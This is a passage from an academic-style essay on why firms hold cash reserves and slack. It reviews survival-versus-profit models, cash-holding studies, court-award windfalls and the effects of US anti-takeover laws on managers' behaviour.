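Some economists doubted that managers could keep doing this for long. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that firms that do not behave like profit maximizers lose money and disappear, whatever their managers think they are doing. In *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup listed a dozen motives that might distract managers from profit, including leisure, prestige and a preference for security, but argued that in a competitive industry none of them was likely to reverse the way firms respond to a new tariff or a change in wages. In his view, security, survival and maximum profit merge in such cases, just as maximizing a car's speed does not mean driving at 120 miles an hour regardless of curves and bumps.

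Machlup was defending a theory about how prices and output change, and a firm could respond as he expected however much cash it held. But survival and profit can conflict when a firm decides how much cash to keep. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, prove that a firm that maximizes profit for its investors is certain to fail eventually, while firms that pay out less may last forever.

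In the simplest version of their model, a firm starts with cash y. Its earnings arrive continuously and are partly random: over a year they average m and have variance s, and past earnings say nothing about future ones. The entrepreneur can withdraw cash at any time but cannot put any back. If X(t) is total earnings up to time t and W(t) is total withdrawals, the firm's cash is

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

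and the firm fails the first time Y(t) reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all withdrawals, discounted at the interest rate r. They considered using earnings instead, but an entrepreneur who maximized discounted earnings would never pay investors anything, because the firm survives longest when nothing is withdrawn.

To maximize profit, the entrepreneur compares a dollar inside the firm with a dollar outside. A dollar outside is worth exactly a dollar. A dollar inside is worth more than that when cash is low, because it helps the firm survive to earn more, but its value as insurance falls as cash builds up. At some level b* the two are equal. The best policy is therefore to pay out nothing while cash is below b* and everything above it. In this version of the model,

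b* = 2·ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ)

where θ and −λ are the positive and negative solutions of ½s·x² + m·x − r = 0.

A firm that pays out everything above b* will eventually fail. Its cash can never exceed b*, and each time it gets there, a long enough run of losses could take it to zero before it returns. The chance of this may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink over time because the firm never builds a bigger cushion. The firm faces that same chance again and again, so failure is certain for the same reason that someone who keeps rolling ten dice will eventually roll ten sixes.

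An entrepreneur who instead withdraws a steady sum w each year, smaller than average earnings, lets the cushion grow. The chance that the firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)·y/s]

For an example with invented numbers, take a firm that earns $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and an interest rate of 5 percent. The formula for b* gives about $419,000. If the firm starts with that much cash, three possible policies compare as follows:

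| Policy | Expected value of payouts | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $419,000 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Pay out $40,000 a year | $669,000 | 57% |
| Pay out $25,000 a year | $468,000 | 88% |

In the last row, investors give up more than half the firm's value for the sake of survival. Pursuing survival also produces a very large reserve. A firm that earns $50,000 a year on average and pays out $25,000 adds an average of $25,000 a year to its reserve for as long as it exists, though its entrepreneur may not particularly want to hold a lot of cash.

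Under the theorem, a fixed ceiling on cash makes failure certain whether the entrepreneur computed it or picked a round number, so satisficers as such have no advantage. A satisficer who keeps three months' wages and pays out the rest will eventually fail too. Only firms without a ceiling can last forever. Dutta and Radner also stress that an entrepreneur who does not maximize profit may be maximizing something else, such as the chance of survival. They contrast this with the evolutionary models of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose firms follow fixed rules because they are boundedly rational. If the old firms in an economy hold large reserves, we cannot tell from that alone whether they are boundedly rational or maximizing something other than profit.

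People seem to confuse survival with profit. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave volunteers a cash account much like that of Dutta and Radner's firm. The volunteers persistently kept too much in the account when the most profitable policy made bankruptcy likely. Oprea shows in a supplement that risk aversion cannot explain this, because only the money they had withdrawn was safe.

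### Who would fund them, and for how long?

Dutta and Radner argue that a productive firm can attract investors without maximizing their returns. Suppose the market requires an expected return of $1.10 for each dollar invested, and a firm could offer $1.30. Its entrepreneur can give investors their $1.10 and do as he likes with the remaining 20 cents. Most people would take it as income, but an entrepreneur who cares about survival can leave it in the firm. Only firms that can just about offer the market return have to maximize profit to get funding.

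Even if new firms of both kinds enter every year, the ratio of maximizers to firms that never fail falls toward zero over time. The number of maximizers levels off because they come to fail about as fast as they enter, while the firms that never fail keep accumulating.

This could take a very long time. By Dutta and Radner's formula, the maximizer in the example survives for 121 years on average if it starts with a full reserve. If ten such firms and one immortal firm appeared every year, the number of maximizers would level off at about 1,210, and the immortal firms would take about 1,200 years to catch up. Raising the ceiling to $838,000, twice the optimum, increases a firm's expected life to about 8,700 years. For practical purposes, such a firm is as durable as one without a ceiling, even though the first is certain to fail eventually and the second may last forever. These figures support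 the more modest conclusion that firms with larger reserves last longer.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Every available course of action carries some risk.
- Returns to a firm's capital diminish as it grows. With constant or increasing returns, the maximum profit would be either zero or infinite.
- A firm that runs out of cash fails, because refinancing costs too much. If refinancing is merely expensive, a maximizer can recover from each crisis, but it will still give up eventually if the cost keeps rising.
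- Competitors cannot copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If they could, no investor would fund anybody but a maximizer.
- Nobody takes over a firm that accumulates too much.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, since Jensen expected raiders to attack firms with growing piles of cash. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover may limit accumulation, but think accumulation may continue if takeovers are costly. Their results on competition for customers were only preliminary, and suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximizers.

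### A model in which maximizers win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their basic model, each firm has a single owner, who cannot borrow, lend or invest elsewhere. The firm buys inputs with the revenue it has kept and sells the output in the next period. The owner then decides how much of the new revenue to consume and how much to reinvest. The model has no randomness, and a firm that doubles its inputs doubles its output.

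Blume and Easley prove that if two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return on the money it keeps, the other firm's share of all the capital in the economy falls to zero. For example, suppose one firm earns 10 percent a year and the other 8 percent, and both owners reinvest the same share of revenue. If the firms start with equal capital, the less profitable one has about 14 percent of their combined capital after 100 years and 1 percent after 250. If a manager uses money badly, the firm's share of capital therefore shrinks steadily, even if the firm never has a crisis.

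Patience can reverse this. An impatient owner might earn 15 percent but reinvest only 90 percent of revenue, so the firm grows by 3.5 percent a year (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). A patient owner who earns only 10 percent but reinvests 95 percent grows by 4.5 percent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045) and outgrows the impatient one. So in this model too, owners benefit from leaving money in the firm, although the money is invested rather than held as cash.

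The two models differ partly because only Dutta and Radner's includes chance. In their model, a run of bad luck can make even a well-managed firm fail, so cash is valuable as protection. Blume and Easley's firms don't face that danger and have no reason to hold idle cash. Dutta and Radner also measure success by the number of surviving firms, while Blume and Easley measure it by shares of capital. Both results could be true of one economy. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the vast majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers end up with most of the wealth.

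"Profit maximization" also means different things in the two models. In Blume and Easley's, a firm maximizes profit if it gets the most revenue from the money it has, and the owner decides how much to withdraw. In Dutta and Radner's, it does so if its withdrawals are worth the most to investors. A firm could easily do one without the other. If it uses every dollar as productively as possible but pays out less than investors would like, it has good prospects of survival in both models.

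Blume and Easley do not think their result justifies treating all firms as maximizers. In one of their examples, price swings ruin two efficient firms and leave only two inefficient ones. When they add a market for capital, investors with mistaken expectations may keep unprofitable firms going indefinitely. They also accept Dutta and Radner's point that, under uncertainty, the rules that are best for survival do not maximize expected profit. They conjecture that selection would then favor rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a measure that gives extra weight to large proportional losses. For example, a gamble that multiplies a firm's money by either 2.2 or 0.4, with equal odds, gains 30 percent on average. But one win and one loss leave the firm with 88 percent of what it had, so a firm that keeps repeating the gamble will almost certainly shrink.

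Satisficers, particularly frugal ones, can therefore survive competition. Competition also makes the evidence on reserves harder to interpret. If firms with small reserves fail more often, a sample of old firms will contain many with large reserves, even if most firms that ever existed did not have them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Precaution, managers' aims, selection and satisficing can all lead to the same bank balance, so researchers have to look at how the balance changes to tell them apart. Downturns are the least helpful case, because firms draw on their reserves when income falls whether they saved the money for that purpose, kept it because managers liked having it, or had it left over.

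A windfall is more informative if it brings in cash without improving the firm's prospects. A maximizer that already has enough cash should pass the money on to the owners, while the managers Jensen describes should spend it. Weaker outside discipline, such as a law that protects managers from takeovers, helps distinguish managers' aims from precaution, because the best precautionary reserve stays the same unless the law also affects the cost of raising money. It distinguishes managers' aims from satisficing less well. If owners can no longer insist on high payouts, the payment that keeps them in the coalition falls, so slack grows by definition and anyone in the firm may end up with it. The best clue in that case is how quickly the firm's behavior changes and in what direction, since managers who had been held back should move quickly toward what they like. That may not be growth, as some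 managers prefer a quiet life.

Unlike the other explanations, selection works on a population of firms. It predicts which firms will still exist in fifty years, but it predicts what a given firm will do only to the extent that long-lived firms tend to be frugal.

| Explanation | After a windfall | After a fall in outside discipline | In a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | The firm tops up its reserve if it is too low, funds any good projects it could not afford before, and pays out the rest | No change, unless raising money becomes harder or easier | The firm draws on its reserve and rebuilds it later; it saves more if the future looks riskier |
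| Managers' aims | Managers spend the money on staff, perquisites or acquisitions, or keep it under their control; owners get little | Staff, perquisites and expansion increase quickly, or effort falls if managers want a quiet life | Managers cut staff and perquisites when profit nears the minimum, but put off deeper cuts until a crisis |
| Survival | Long-lived firms keep much of the money, with no fixed ceiling | More cash-rich firms stay independent, so average reserves rise slowly across the population | Firms with thin reserves fail, so the average reserve among those left may rise |
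| Satisficing | Slack jumps and then fades as members raise their demands; nobody looks hard for the best use | Slack grows and spreads among members; search slows while results still meet targets | Missed targets set off a search close to the problem; members bargain again and use up slack |

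## What large samples of firms show

Because public companies must publish their accounts, researchers can follow the reserves of thousands of firms for decades. But they can't directly observe slack in Cyert and March's sense, so every large study relies on proxy measures.

### How researchers measure slack

Most measures are ratios, which make it possible to compare small firms with large ones.

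| Measure | Kind of slack | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cash ratio: cash and marketable securities relative to assets | Unabsorbed | Securities listed elsewhere in the accounts; cash already set aside for a project |
| Current ratio: assets due to become cash within a year, relative to bills due within a year | Unabsorbed | Whether customers will pay and the stock will sell |
| Overheads relative to sales | Absorbed | Surplus on the shop floor; it also counts useful office staff as slack |
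| Stock relative to sales | Absorbed | Whether the firm needs the stock to fill orders |
| Debt relative to the owners' stake | Unused borrowing capacity | Whether anyone would actually lend |

If the print shop's owner spends the $60,000 surplus on raises for the office staff, overheads go up and a researcher can see the increase. A raise for the press operators counts as a production cost, so it would not show up as slack on any of these measures.

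Sigerstad measured unabsorbed slack as cash plus unpaid customer bills minus short-term debts, all divided by sales. This measure can be negative because many firms run on short-term credit, but Cyert and March's theory does not allow for negative slack. In the same sample, firms whose absorbed slack was growing tended to lose unabsorbed slack (correlation −0.43), so adding the two together could hide large changes in both.

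Unused credit is the hardest kind of slack to observe. Opler and colleagues had no data on credit lines, and they point out that a bank may cancel one just when the firm most needs the money. Low debt is also ambiguous, since the firm may be cautious or unable to borrow.

### Do firms aim for a particular amount of cash?

Opler and colleagues studied American public companies from 1971 to 1994, excluding financial firms and utilities. They had 87,117 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The median holding of cash and securities was 6.5 percent of a firm's other assets, but in a quarter of the observations it was more than 17 percent.

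To find out whether firms have a target, they took 1,048 firms with complete records and checked whether those with too much cash one year had less the next. Since nobody outside a firm knows its target, they tried three estimates:

| Estimated target | Share of the gap closed in a year | Share of the variation in cash changes explained |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own average over five years | 33% | 8% |
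| The usual level for its size and its industry's volatility | 21% | 10% |
| A prediction that also uses growth prospects, debt, research spending and other features | 26% | 14% |

At these speeds, half of any gap closes in two to three years. This suggests that firms want only a limited amount of cash, because an agent that always wanted more would have no reason to reduce its holdings.

The result does not show how firms choose their targets, because both a maximizer with a precautionary motive and a satisficer who wants three months' wages in the bank have targets. A target based on the firm's own history resembles an aspiration level, while one predicted from many features of the firm is closer to what a precautionary calculation would give. The predicted target fits somewhat better but still leaves 86 percent of the variation unexplained.

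A target based on past balances can also drift upward. Suppose the print shop has held $60,000 for years when a windfall raises the balance to $160,000. Each year the owner closes a third of the gap between the current balance and the average of the latest five. The balance falls by about $27,000 in the first year, but the windfall has also raised the average. The balance and the average eventually meet at $120,000, twice the old reserve. A researcher would correctly see cash returning to a target, but repeated windfalls could keep raising the reserve.

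Opler and colleagues also tested the financing hierarchy, in which firms have no cash target and their cash rises and falls with their surpluses and shortages. It explained 13 percent of the variation, about as much as the best target model. Combining it with a target explained 21 to 27 percent, so firms seem to have a target but also let surpluses and shortages move their cash away from it.

Comparisons between firms mostly support the view that firms hold cash as a precaution. Small firms, firms in volatile industries and firms with good growth prospects held more cash. In a sample of 2,400 firms from 1994, those that could borrow easily because they had an investment-grade credit rating held about 40 percent less cash than otherwise similar firms. But when Opler and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, firms held less cash when their industry was more volatile. Precaution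 may therefore explain differences between firms, such as why a biotechnology company holds more cash than a grocer, better than it explains changes in one firm's holdings.

### What happens to the excess

Some firms held far more than the model predicted. Chrysler had $5.1 billion in 1994, more than $3.9 billion above the prediction. Even the $7.5 billion ceiling that its management accepted in 1996 was several times the predicted amount.

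Jensen's theory implies that managers will spend such money, above all in firms with poor growth prospects. Opler and colleagues sorted firms with excess cash into four groups by how much they had. The excess averaged 1 percent of other assets in the lowest group and 58 percent in the highest. Yet among firms with poor prospects, those in the highest group spent only a little more the following year, as a share of their other assets:

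- Capital spending was higher by 1.3 percentage points.
- Spending on acquisitions was higher by 0.7 points.
- Payments to shareholders were higher by 1.3 points.

These firms kept most of the money as idle reserves and used little of it to expand. Jarrad Harford, in a 1998 paper that Opler and colleagues discuss, found that cash-rich firms were more likely to make acquisitions, and that their acquisitions were more likely to reduce shareholders' wealth. The two findings are compatible, since a few firms can make bad acquisitions while most make none.

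Excess cash could last for years. Of the firms that entered the top quarter for the first time, 55.5 percent were still there a year later and 38.8 percent after five years, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. These percentages exclude firms that had dropped out of the data, about half of the original group by the fifth year.

Firms that did lose a large amount of excess cash quickly had usually made operating losses. The cash seems to have served as a reserve, but Opler and colleagues note that it may also let managers put off changes they need to make. The accounts also don't show whether a loss came from falling demand or generous pay. If a firm's members slowly claim its surplus through higher wages, as Cyert and March would expect, the researcher sees weaker operating results and a shrinking bank balance.

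Opler and colleagues conclude that managers accumulate excess cash when they can, apparently because they are too cautious. Part of their evidence is that surpluses and shortages changed cash holdings more in firms that were already above their target. Each dollar of surplus or shortage changed cash by 24 to 36 cents in those firms and by 12 to 17 cents in the others. However, this estimate treats surpluses and shortages alike, and a firm with plenty of cash has a good reason to use it to cover a shortage.

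They found little sign that weak outside control was responsible. If managers were hoarding cash for themselves, firms with charter amendments that deter takeovers should hold more of it, but in 1994 these firms held no more than others. This is a poor test, though, because firms choose whether to adopt such amendments.

### The rise since 1980

Opler and colleagues followed the median firm in two fixed size ranges and saw little long-run change in cash holdings between the 1960s and 1994. In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, however, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) averaged across American industrial firms of all sizes and report that the ratio of cash to assets more than doubled from 1980 to 2006. By then, the average firm could have paid off all its debts with its cash.

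Bates and colleagues attribute the rise in cash ratios partly to riskier cash flows, which fits the precautionary motive. They found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed. Firms also did more research and held less inventory and fewer unpaid customer bills. Part of the increase may therefore be slack that firms used to hold in other forms. If a manufacturer cuts its spare parts from two months' supply to two weeks' and holds more cash instead, its cash ratio rises even though its total cushion may not.

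By the 2010s, the amount of cash that companies held had become a political issue. In *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019) put the cash and marketable securities of non-financial corporations at close to $4 trillion. They note that academics had mainly explained such holdings as a precaution, and they compare that explanation with foreign taxes, which matter most for the largest firms.

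### The largest holders

Precaution is an odd explanation for Apple's savings, since the company has an excellent credit rating and can borrow whenever it likes. In *The Savings of Corporate Giants*, Darmouni and Mota (2022) examined what such firms own, using data they collected by hand from the footnotes of annual reports. The data cover two hundred large American firms from 2000 to the first quarter of 2020.

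The database most researchers use recorded $75 billion of cash and short-term investments for Apple in 2017. The footnotes to Apple's accounts listed $268 billion of financial assets, of which only $24 billion was cash or something close to it. A study could therefore report Apple's reserve as $24 billion, $75 billion or $268 billion, depending on how it defines a reserve.

The sampled firms' financial assets grew from $630 billion in 2004 to $1.6 trillion in 2017. By then bonds made up 45 percent of the total, slightly more than cash and close substitutes. Their holdings of other companies' bonds had tripled in five years to about $400 billion. These bonds pay more than cash but are riskier and harder to sell in a crisis, so they are a strange choice for an emergency fund.

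Darmouni and Mota think taxes are the main reason. Before 2018, an American multinational owed tax at home when it brought foreign profits back, so it could save money by leaving them abroad and investing them. A reform passed in 2017 removed much of this advantage. Apple soon announced that it would aim to hold no more cash than debt "over time". By 2019 it had cut its holdings of corporate bonds by $67 billion and increased its cash and close substitutes by $21 billion. The sampled firms' financial assets fell by $300 billion to $400 billion in total (the paper gives both figures), and about three-quarters of this went to shareholders.

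So part of what looked like a desire for resources was reluctance to pay a tax. The firms had sought these holdings in the sense that they arranged their affairs to keep them, but many let them go once the penalty for doing so fell. The tax cannot explain why more than $1.2 trillion remained after it was gone.

The firms' response to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is evidence that they built up cash as a precaution. In the first quarter of 2020, their financial assets grew by $100 billion, while their cash and close substitutes grew by $150 billion and their corporate bond holdings did not increase.

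The growth before 2017 is also limited evidence about the typical firm. Ten firms held more than half of the financial assets. Technology companies had always held more than 20 percent of their assets in this form and pharmaceutical companies more than 30 percent, compared with under 10 percent in other sectors. Most of the increase came from the rapid growth of these technology and pharmaceutical companies. The total can therefore rise sharply even if no firm wants a larger reserve for its size than before. The data end before the boom in spending on AI data centers, so the 2017 figures are not a guide to what the largest technology firms hold today.

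### Good times and bad times

The cash data broadly fit Cyert and March's prediction about good and bad times. Firms had excess cash after doing well and were short of it after doing badly. When firms jumped from the bottom quarter of excess cash to the top quarter within a year, their operating cash flow improved by an average of 15 percent of their non-cash assets, and they kept the money, barely changing their spending.

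This seems to contradict Sigerstad's finding that good or bad times explain little about slack. The study covered Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and 127 of their suppliers from 1992 to 1998. Sigerstad rated each industry by its growth in sales, margins, employment, value added and number of establishments, and compared this with the growth of slack in each firm. Many firms in growing industries reduced their slack, and four firms in shrinking industries increased it. The statistical models explained 87 percent of the variation in unabsorbed slack and 46 percent in absorbed slack, and firms' earlier slack accounted for most of what they explained.

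Sigerstad concludes that managers choose their slack more freely than Cyert and March allowed. The evidence for this is thin, for several reasons:

- Nearly all the industries were growing in those years, so the study has little to say about bad times.
- The chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated one was 21 percent for absorbed slack and 5 percent for unabsorbed slack, when the industry rating entered the model first. A failure to find an effect therefore means little.
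- The measure of earlier slack was the first year of the same series from which Sigerstad calculated growth. A firm with a freakishly high first year will show a decline afterwards, even if its managers have no policy on slack.
- Sigerstad squared the growth figures before running the models, which makes a fall in slack look the same as a rise.

The two studies can also be reconciled, because Opler and colleagues tracked each firm's performance, while Sigerstad tracked its industry's. A badly run supplier can lose money in a booming industry, and its members will then use up its slack, as the theory predicts. Cyert and March's explanation depends on the firm's own resources, so Opler and colleagues' comparison tests it more directly. The test is not decisive, because precaution and the financing hierarchy predict the same pattern.

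Sigerstad also raises the possibility that a powerful firm may get others to hold its slack, which would then be missing from the firm's own accounts. For example, a manufacturer that can demand parts at a day's notice can rely on its suppliers' stock instead of keeping its own. The three car manufacturers cut their stock and overheads by about 2 percent of sales a year, while those of the suppliers rose slightly. But the suppliers' increase was small enough to be due to chance, and suppliers that depended more on the three manufacturers did not build slack any faster.

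### Whether slack helps

A larger body of research tests whether slack improves performance, with mixed results. Some studies find that a little slack helps but a lot hurts. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, followed 951 new manufacturing firms for nine years. The link between financial slack and profit was strongest in stable industries with little growth. They argue that such industries offer few ready-made opportunities and attract little outside investment, so a new firm has to develop its own opportunities with its own money.

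Findings like this help show whether slack is useful (Goal Realization in Thorstad's terms), not whether firms seek it (Goal Pursuit). The two can differ, since the managers Jensen describes seek resources that make their firms perform worse. If the evidence is only a correlation between slack and performance, it is uncertain whether slack is useful, because profitable firms have more money left over and good managers may produce both the profit and the reserve.

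One study in this literature, *Swinging a Double-Edged Sword* (Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd, 2011), does examine what firms pursue, using accounts and questionnaires from more than 900 firms over six years. Slack had a direct positive effect on growth, as Penrose would expect of managers with idle resources to use. But managers in firms with more slack also looked less actively for new opportunities, which held growth back. Bradley and his coauthors suggest that managers with ample resources become complacent and want to protect what they have.

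## Natural experiments: windfalls and weaker outside discipline

Firms with a lot of slack differ from other firms in many ways, so a correlation cannot show how spare cash or weak control by owners affects what managers do. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events that most of the managers did not choose and that change a firm's cash or its owners' power while leaving most other things unchanged. Economists have studied court awards, which give firms extra cash, and state anti-takeover laws, which give managers more freedom.

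### Eleven firms that won in court

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for firms that had received a large sum without gaining any new reason to invest. Newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 gave them 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits. They then discarded all but 11:

- They dropped 76, mostly because the dispute had some bearing on the firm's current business or ownership. In other cases the award was not in cash, or the details were secret.
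- In 16 more, the award was too small compared with the firm's operating income.
- Two had not filed complete records for the five years before and after the award.
- Five had lost.

Four of the remaining firms had sued AT&T over practices that had ended or products they had mostly stopped making. The largest award went to the oil company Pennzoil, which received $2.3 billion from Texaco after taxes and legal fees. The median award was only $8.9 million, but the median firm's award equaled 22 percent of its assets.

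If the managers were acting in the owners' interest, they should have passed most of this money on to them. The median firm earned only 1 percent on its sales, and its Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the accounting value of its assets, was 0.52. A ratio below 1 suggests that a dollar invested in the firm creates less than a dollar of value. Tobin's Q describes the average dollar already invested rather than the next one, but these firms were also investing very little in their own businesses.

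| Change after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Purchases of other businesses | 101% |
| Ordinary investment above its earlier level | 6% |
| Increase in dividends | 0% |
| Purchases of the firm's own shares | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |

Each line's median can come from a different firm, so the column does not show a single firm's budget. Still, the firms mostly put the money into businesses rather than holding it as cash. Six of the eleven spent at least the full award on acquisitions. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC Resources, which had mined uranium, bought a communications carrier and began training pilots. Several of these ventures failed quickly, and DASA sold two of its three new businesses within two years.

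The firms did return some money to shareholders, but selectively. Managers and families owned much of the stock in Howell and Jamesbury, the only two firms that paid out a large part of their awards as dividends. Most of the share purchases bought out large outside investors. Berkey Photo, for example, paid its biggest shareholder more than the market price for a 16 percent stake. Three months earlier, that shareholder had been planning to raise the stake to 45 percent. At Howell, the chief executive's holding rose from 30 to 53 percent. Although lawyers had won the money, the median firm's top three executives received 84 percent more cash pay than in the years before the award.

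Blanchard and colleagues infer that managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. Buying out a powerful shareholder and diversifying both serve that aim. Diversifying makes a firm less attractive to a raider, who could spend its cash at once but would have to run or sell an unfamiliar division. San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged into other firms within three years, which Blanchard and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that leaving cash in the bank invites a takeover by another manager who will waste it, so managers protect their own positions by spending it first, even wastefully.

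Three mergers are weak evidence, and the causation could be reversed, since managers who expect to sell the firm have little reason to buy another. But the idea matters for the survival models of Dutta and Radner, which leave out takeovers. Where raiders are active, managers who care about survival may prefer to hold resources in a form that doesn't attract them.

Some of the evidence also fits the more charitable explanation that the managers had lacked the cash to do what shareholders would have liked. Jamesbury built a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award. Closing a bad business also costs money. Seven of the eleven firms discontinued nothing in the two years before the award, but only one discontinued nothing in the two years after it. San/Bar dismissed 45 percent of its employees, and cleaning up UNC's mines cost about half of what the company had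 won. A shortage of cash explains the closures and the new plant, but it explains the oil wells poorly.

The record also doesn't look much like the slow bargaining over a surplus that Cyert and March's theory predicts. The executives' raises fit the theory, but the managers also looked for new businesses, which takes more effort than a firm with money to spare should need to make.

### A larger windfall in Germany

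A sample of eleven firms, most of them in poor health, cannot show what a typical firm does. *Cash windfalls and acquisitions* (von Beschwitz, 2018) studies a German tax reform that let companies sell their stakes in other companies tax free. Companies that could raise cash this way became 14 percent more likely to acquire another firm (19 percent in an earlier draft, von Beschwitz, 2016). Investors also thought less of the deals, and the return on the buyer's shares when it announced an acquisition fell by 1.2 percentage points. Both effects were stronger for larger windfalls, which supports Jensen's theory that managers spend spare cash on poor projects.

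The effect is modest next to that in the American court cases. A firm with a 20 percent chance of making an acquisition would have had about a 23 percent chance with the windfall, so most firms that received one bought nothing they would not have bought anyway. The reform also differed from a court award because it made it cheaper for companies to turn stakes they already owned into cash. The form of their slack therefore seems to matter to managers, as we would expect if selling a stake and paying the tax had been enough trouble to put them off.

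Freed cash does not always go into acquisitions. After the American tax reform of 2017, most of it went to shareholders.

### Two plants in New York

Laws against takeovers give managers more freedom in how they spend a company's money, without adding to that money as a windfall does. In the 1980s, raiders often borrowed to buy a company against its managers' wishes and repaid the loan by selling parts of it. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which blocked such sales and mergers for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed before the raider built up a large stake. Because boards usually listened to managers, the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

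Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from takeovers. A takeover law covers companies legally registered in a state, wherever they operate, so its effect can be studied by comparing factories in the same place. This avoids confusing the effect of a law with changes in the economy of the state that passed it. For example, two factories in New York face the same local wages, unions and recessions, even if one belongs to a company registered in Delaware and the other to a company registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first factory's managers gained protection.

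Suppose that hourly pay at the first factory then rises from $10.00 to $10.60, while pay at the second rises from $10.00 to $10.47. The effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, 13 cents or 1.3 percent. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this comparison, called difference-in-differences, for all plants and years at once with an equation of the form

y = plant + state of registration + year + ρ·(local average) + δ·L

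The outcome, y, is a measure such as the logarithm of pay. The first three terms let the usual level of y differ by plant, state of registration and year. The local average is the average of y that year across the other plants located in the same state. L is 1 if the company's state of registration has passed a law and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of the law. The data came from the Census Bureau and covered manufacturing plants of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995, with one observation per plant per year and 224,188 in total.

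Under the laws, pay rose by 1.3 percent for production workers and by about 4 percent in head offices and other administrative sites. The rate at which firms closed or sold plants, normally about 9 percent a year, fell by more than 2 percentage points. The rate at which they built or bought plants, normally 6 to 7 percent, fell by almost as much, so firms' size did not change noticeably. The estimated change in employment was -0.8 percent, with a margin of error from about -4.5 to about +3 percent. Plants also fell by more than one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points.

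Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers what the economist John Hicks in 1935 called a quiet life. Managers who wanted an empire would have used their new freedom to expand. But closing a plant means confronting unions and the people who run it, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues in other divisions. Generous pay also helps managers avoid conflict. The result is more absorbed slack, in the form of high wages and old plants, with little or no expansion.

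In contrast to the other findings, the number of staff in head offices rose by 8 to 11 percent, as Williamson's theory about managers' fondness for staff would predict. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the only active empire building they found. The finding rests on weaker data, which cover only four years and don't include the offices' locations.

The timing of the changes bears on whether these managers were satisficing. Production pay was 0.9 percent higher in the year a law passed and 1.9 percent higher two or more years later, while the fall in closures grew from 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Cyert and March's theory implies this kind of gradual change if shareholders lose bargaining power and other members of the coalition slowly claim what the shareholders used to get. The fall in new plants, by contrast, came at once and did not grow. New plants had been unusually common in the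 year before the laws, so part of the fall may be the end of a burst of building.

### Where managers relax and where they play safe

Managers can only take it easy if the firm can afford it. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, applied the same method to the accounts of 10,960 firms and asked whether competition made a difference. They measured it with the Herfindahl index,

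H = Σ s²

where s is each firm's share of its industry's sales. Ten equal printers in a market give an index of 0.1 and two give 0.5, so a higher number means less competition.

After the laws, operating profit fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, from about 7.4 percent of assets. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of the sample and by only 0.1 in the most competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of inputs rose only where competition was weak. Giroud and Mueller found no increase in investment, growth or acquisitions, so they too favor the quiet-life explanation. They add that firms in competitive industries may still have some slack, since the results show only that the laws did not increase it.

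Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, disagree about acquisitions. Using data on firms from 1976 to 2006, they report that protected firms raised their cash holdings by 13 percent and made 27 percent more acquisitions, two-thirds of them outside their own industry. Investors disliked these purchases, and the buyer's shares fell by an average of 1.2 percent around the announcement. Laziness cannot explain the increase in acquisitions, because buying a company is hard work.

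A desire to run larger firms does not explain the increase in diversifying acquisitions well either. Jensen's theory predicts such acquisitions by firms with plenty of cash flow and little debt, but Gormley and Matsa found the increase among firms with weak cash flow and heavy debt. It was concentrated among managers who owned a lot of their firm's stock, and it was strongest under chief executives younger than 55. Both groups have much to lose if the firm fails. The acquired firms tended to be large and to produce plenty of cash. Managers who increased their acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years. Gormley and Matsa conclude that these managers were reducing risk for their own sake, at the owners' expense.

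They blame the earlier failure to find this on statistical errors. One is controlling for things that a law may itself have changed. For example, if protected firms grow by buying others, comparing only firms of equal size misses part of the law's effect.

The 27 percent increase is small in absolute terms, at 0.027 extra acquisitions per firm per year, or one every 37 years for the average firm. A small group of worried managers could produce it while most other managers took life easier. Gormley and Matsa's other results are consistent with this, since profits tended to fall after the laws in firms with little debt or little managerial ownership. Managers' aims therefore seem to vary with their circumstances, and an average over all firms hides this.

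### Did the laws protect anyone?

All these studies assume that managers were exposed to raiders before the laws and safer afterwards. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, challenge this on several grounds:

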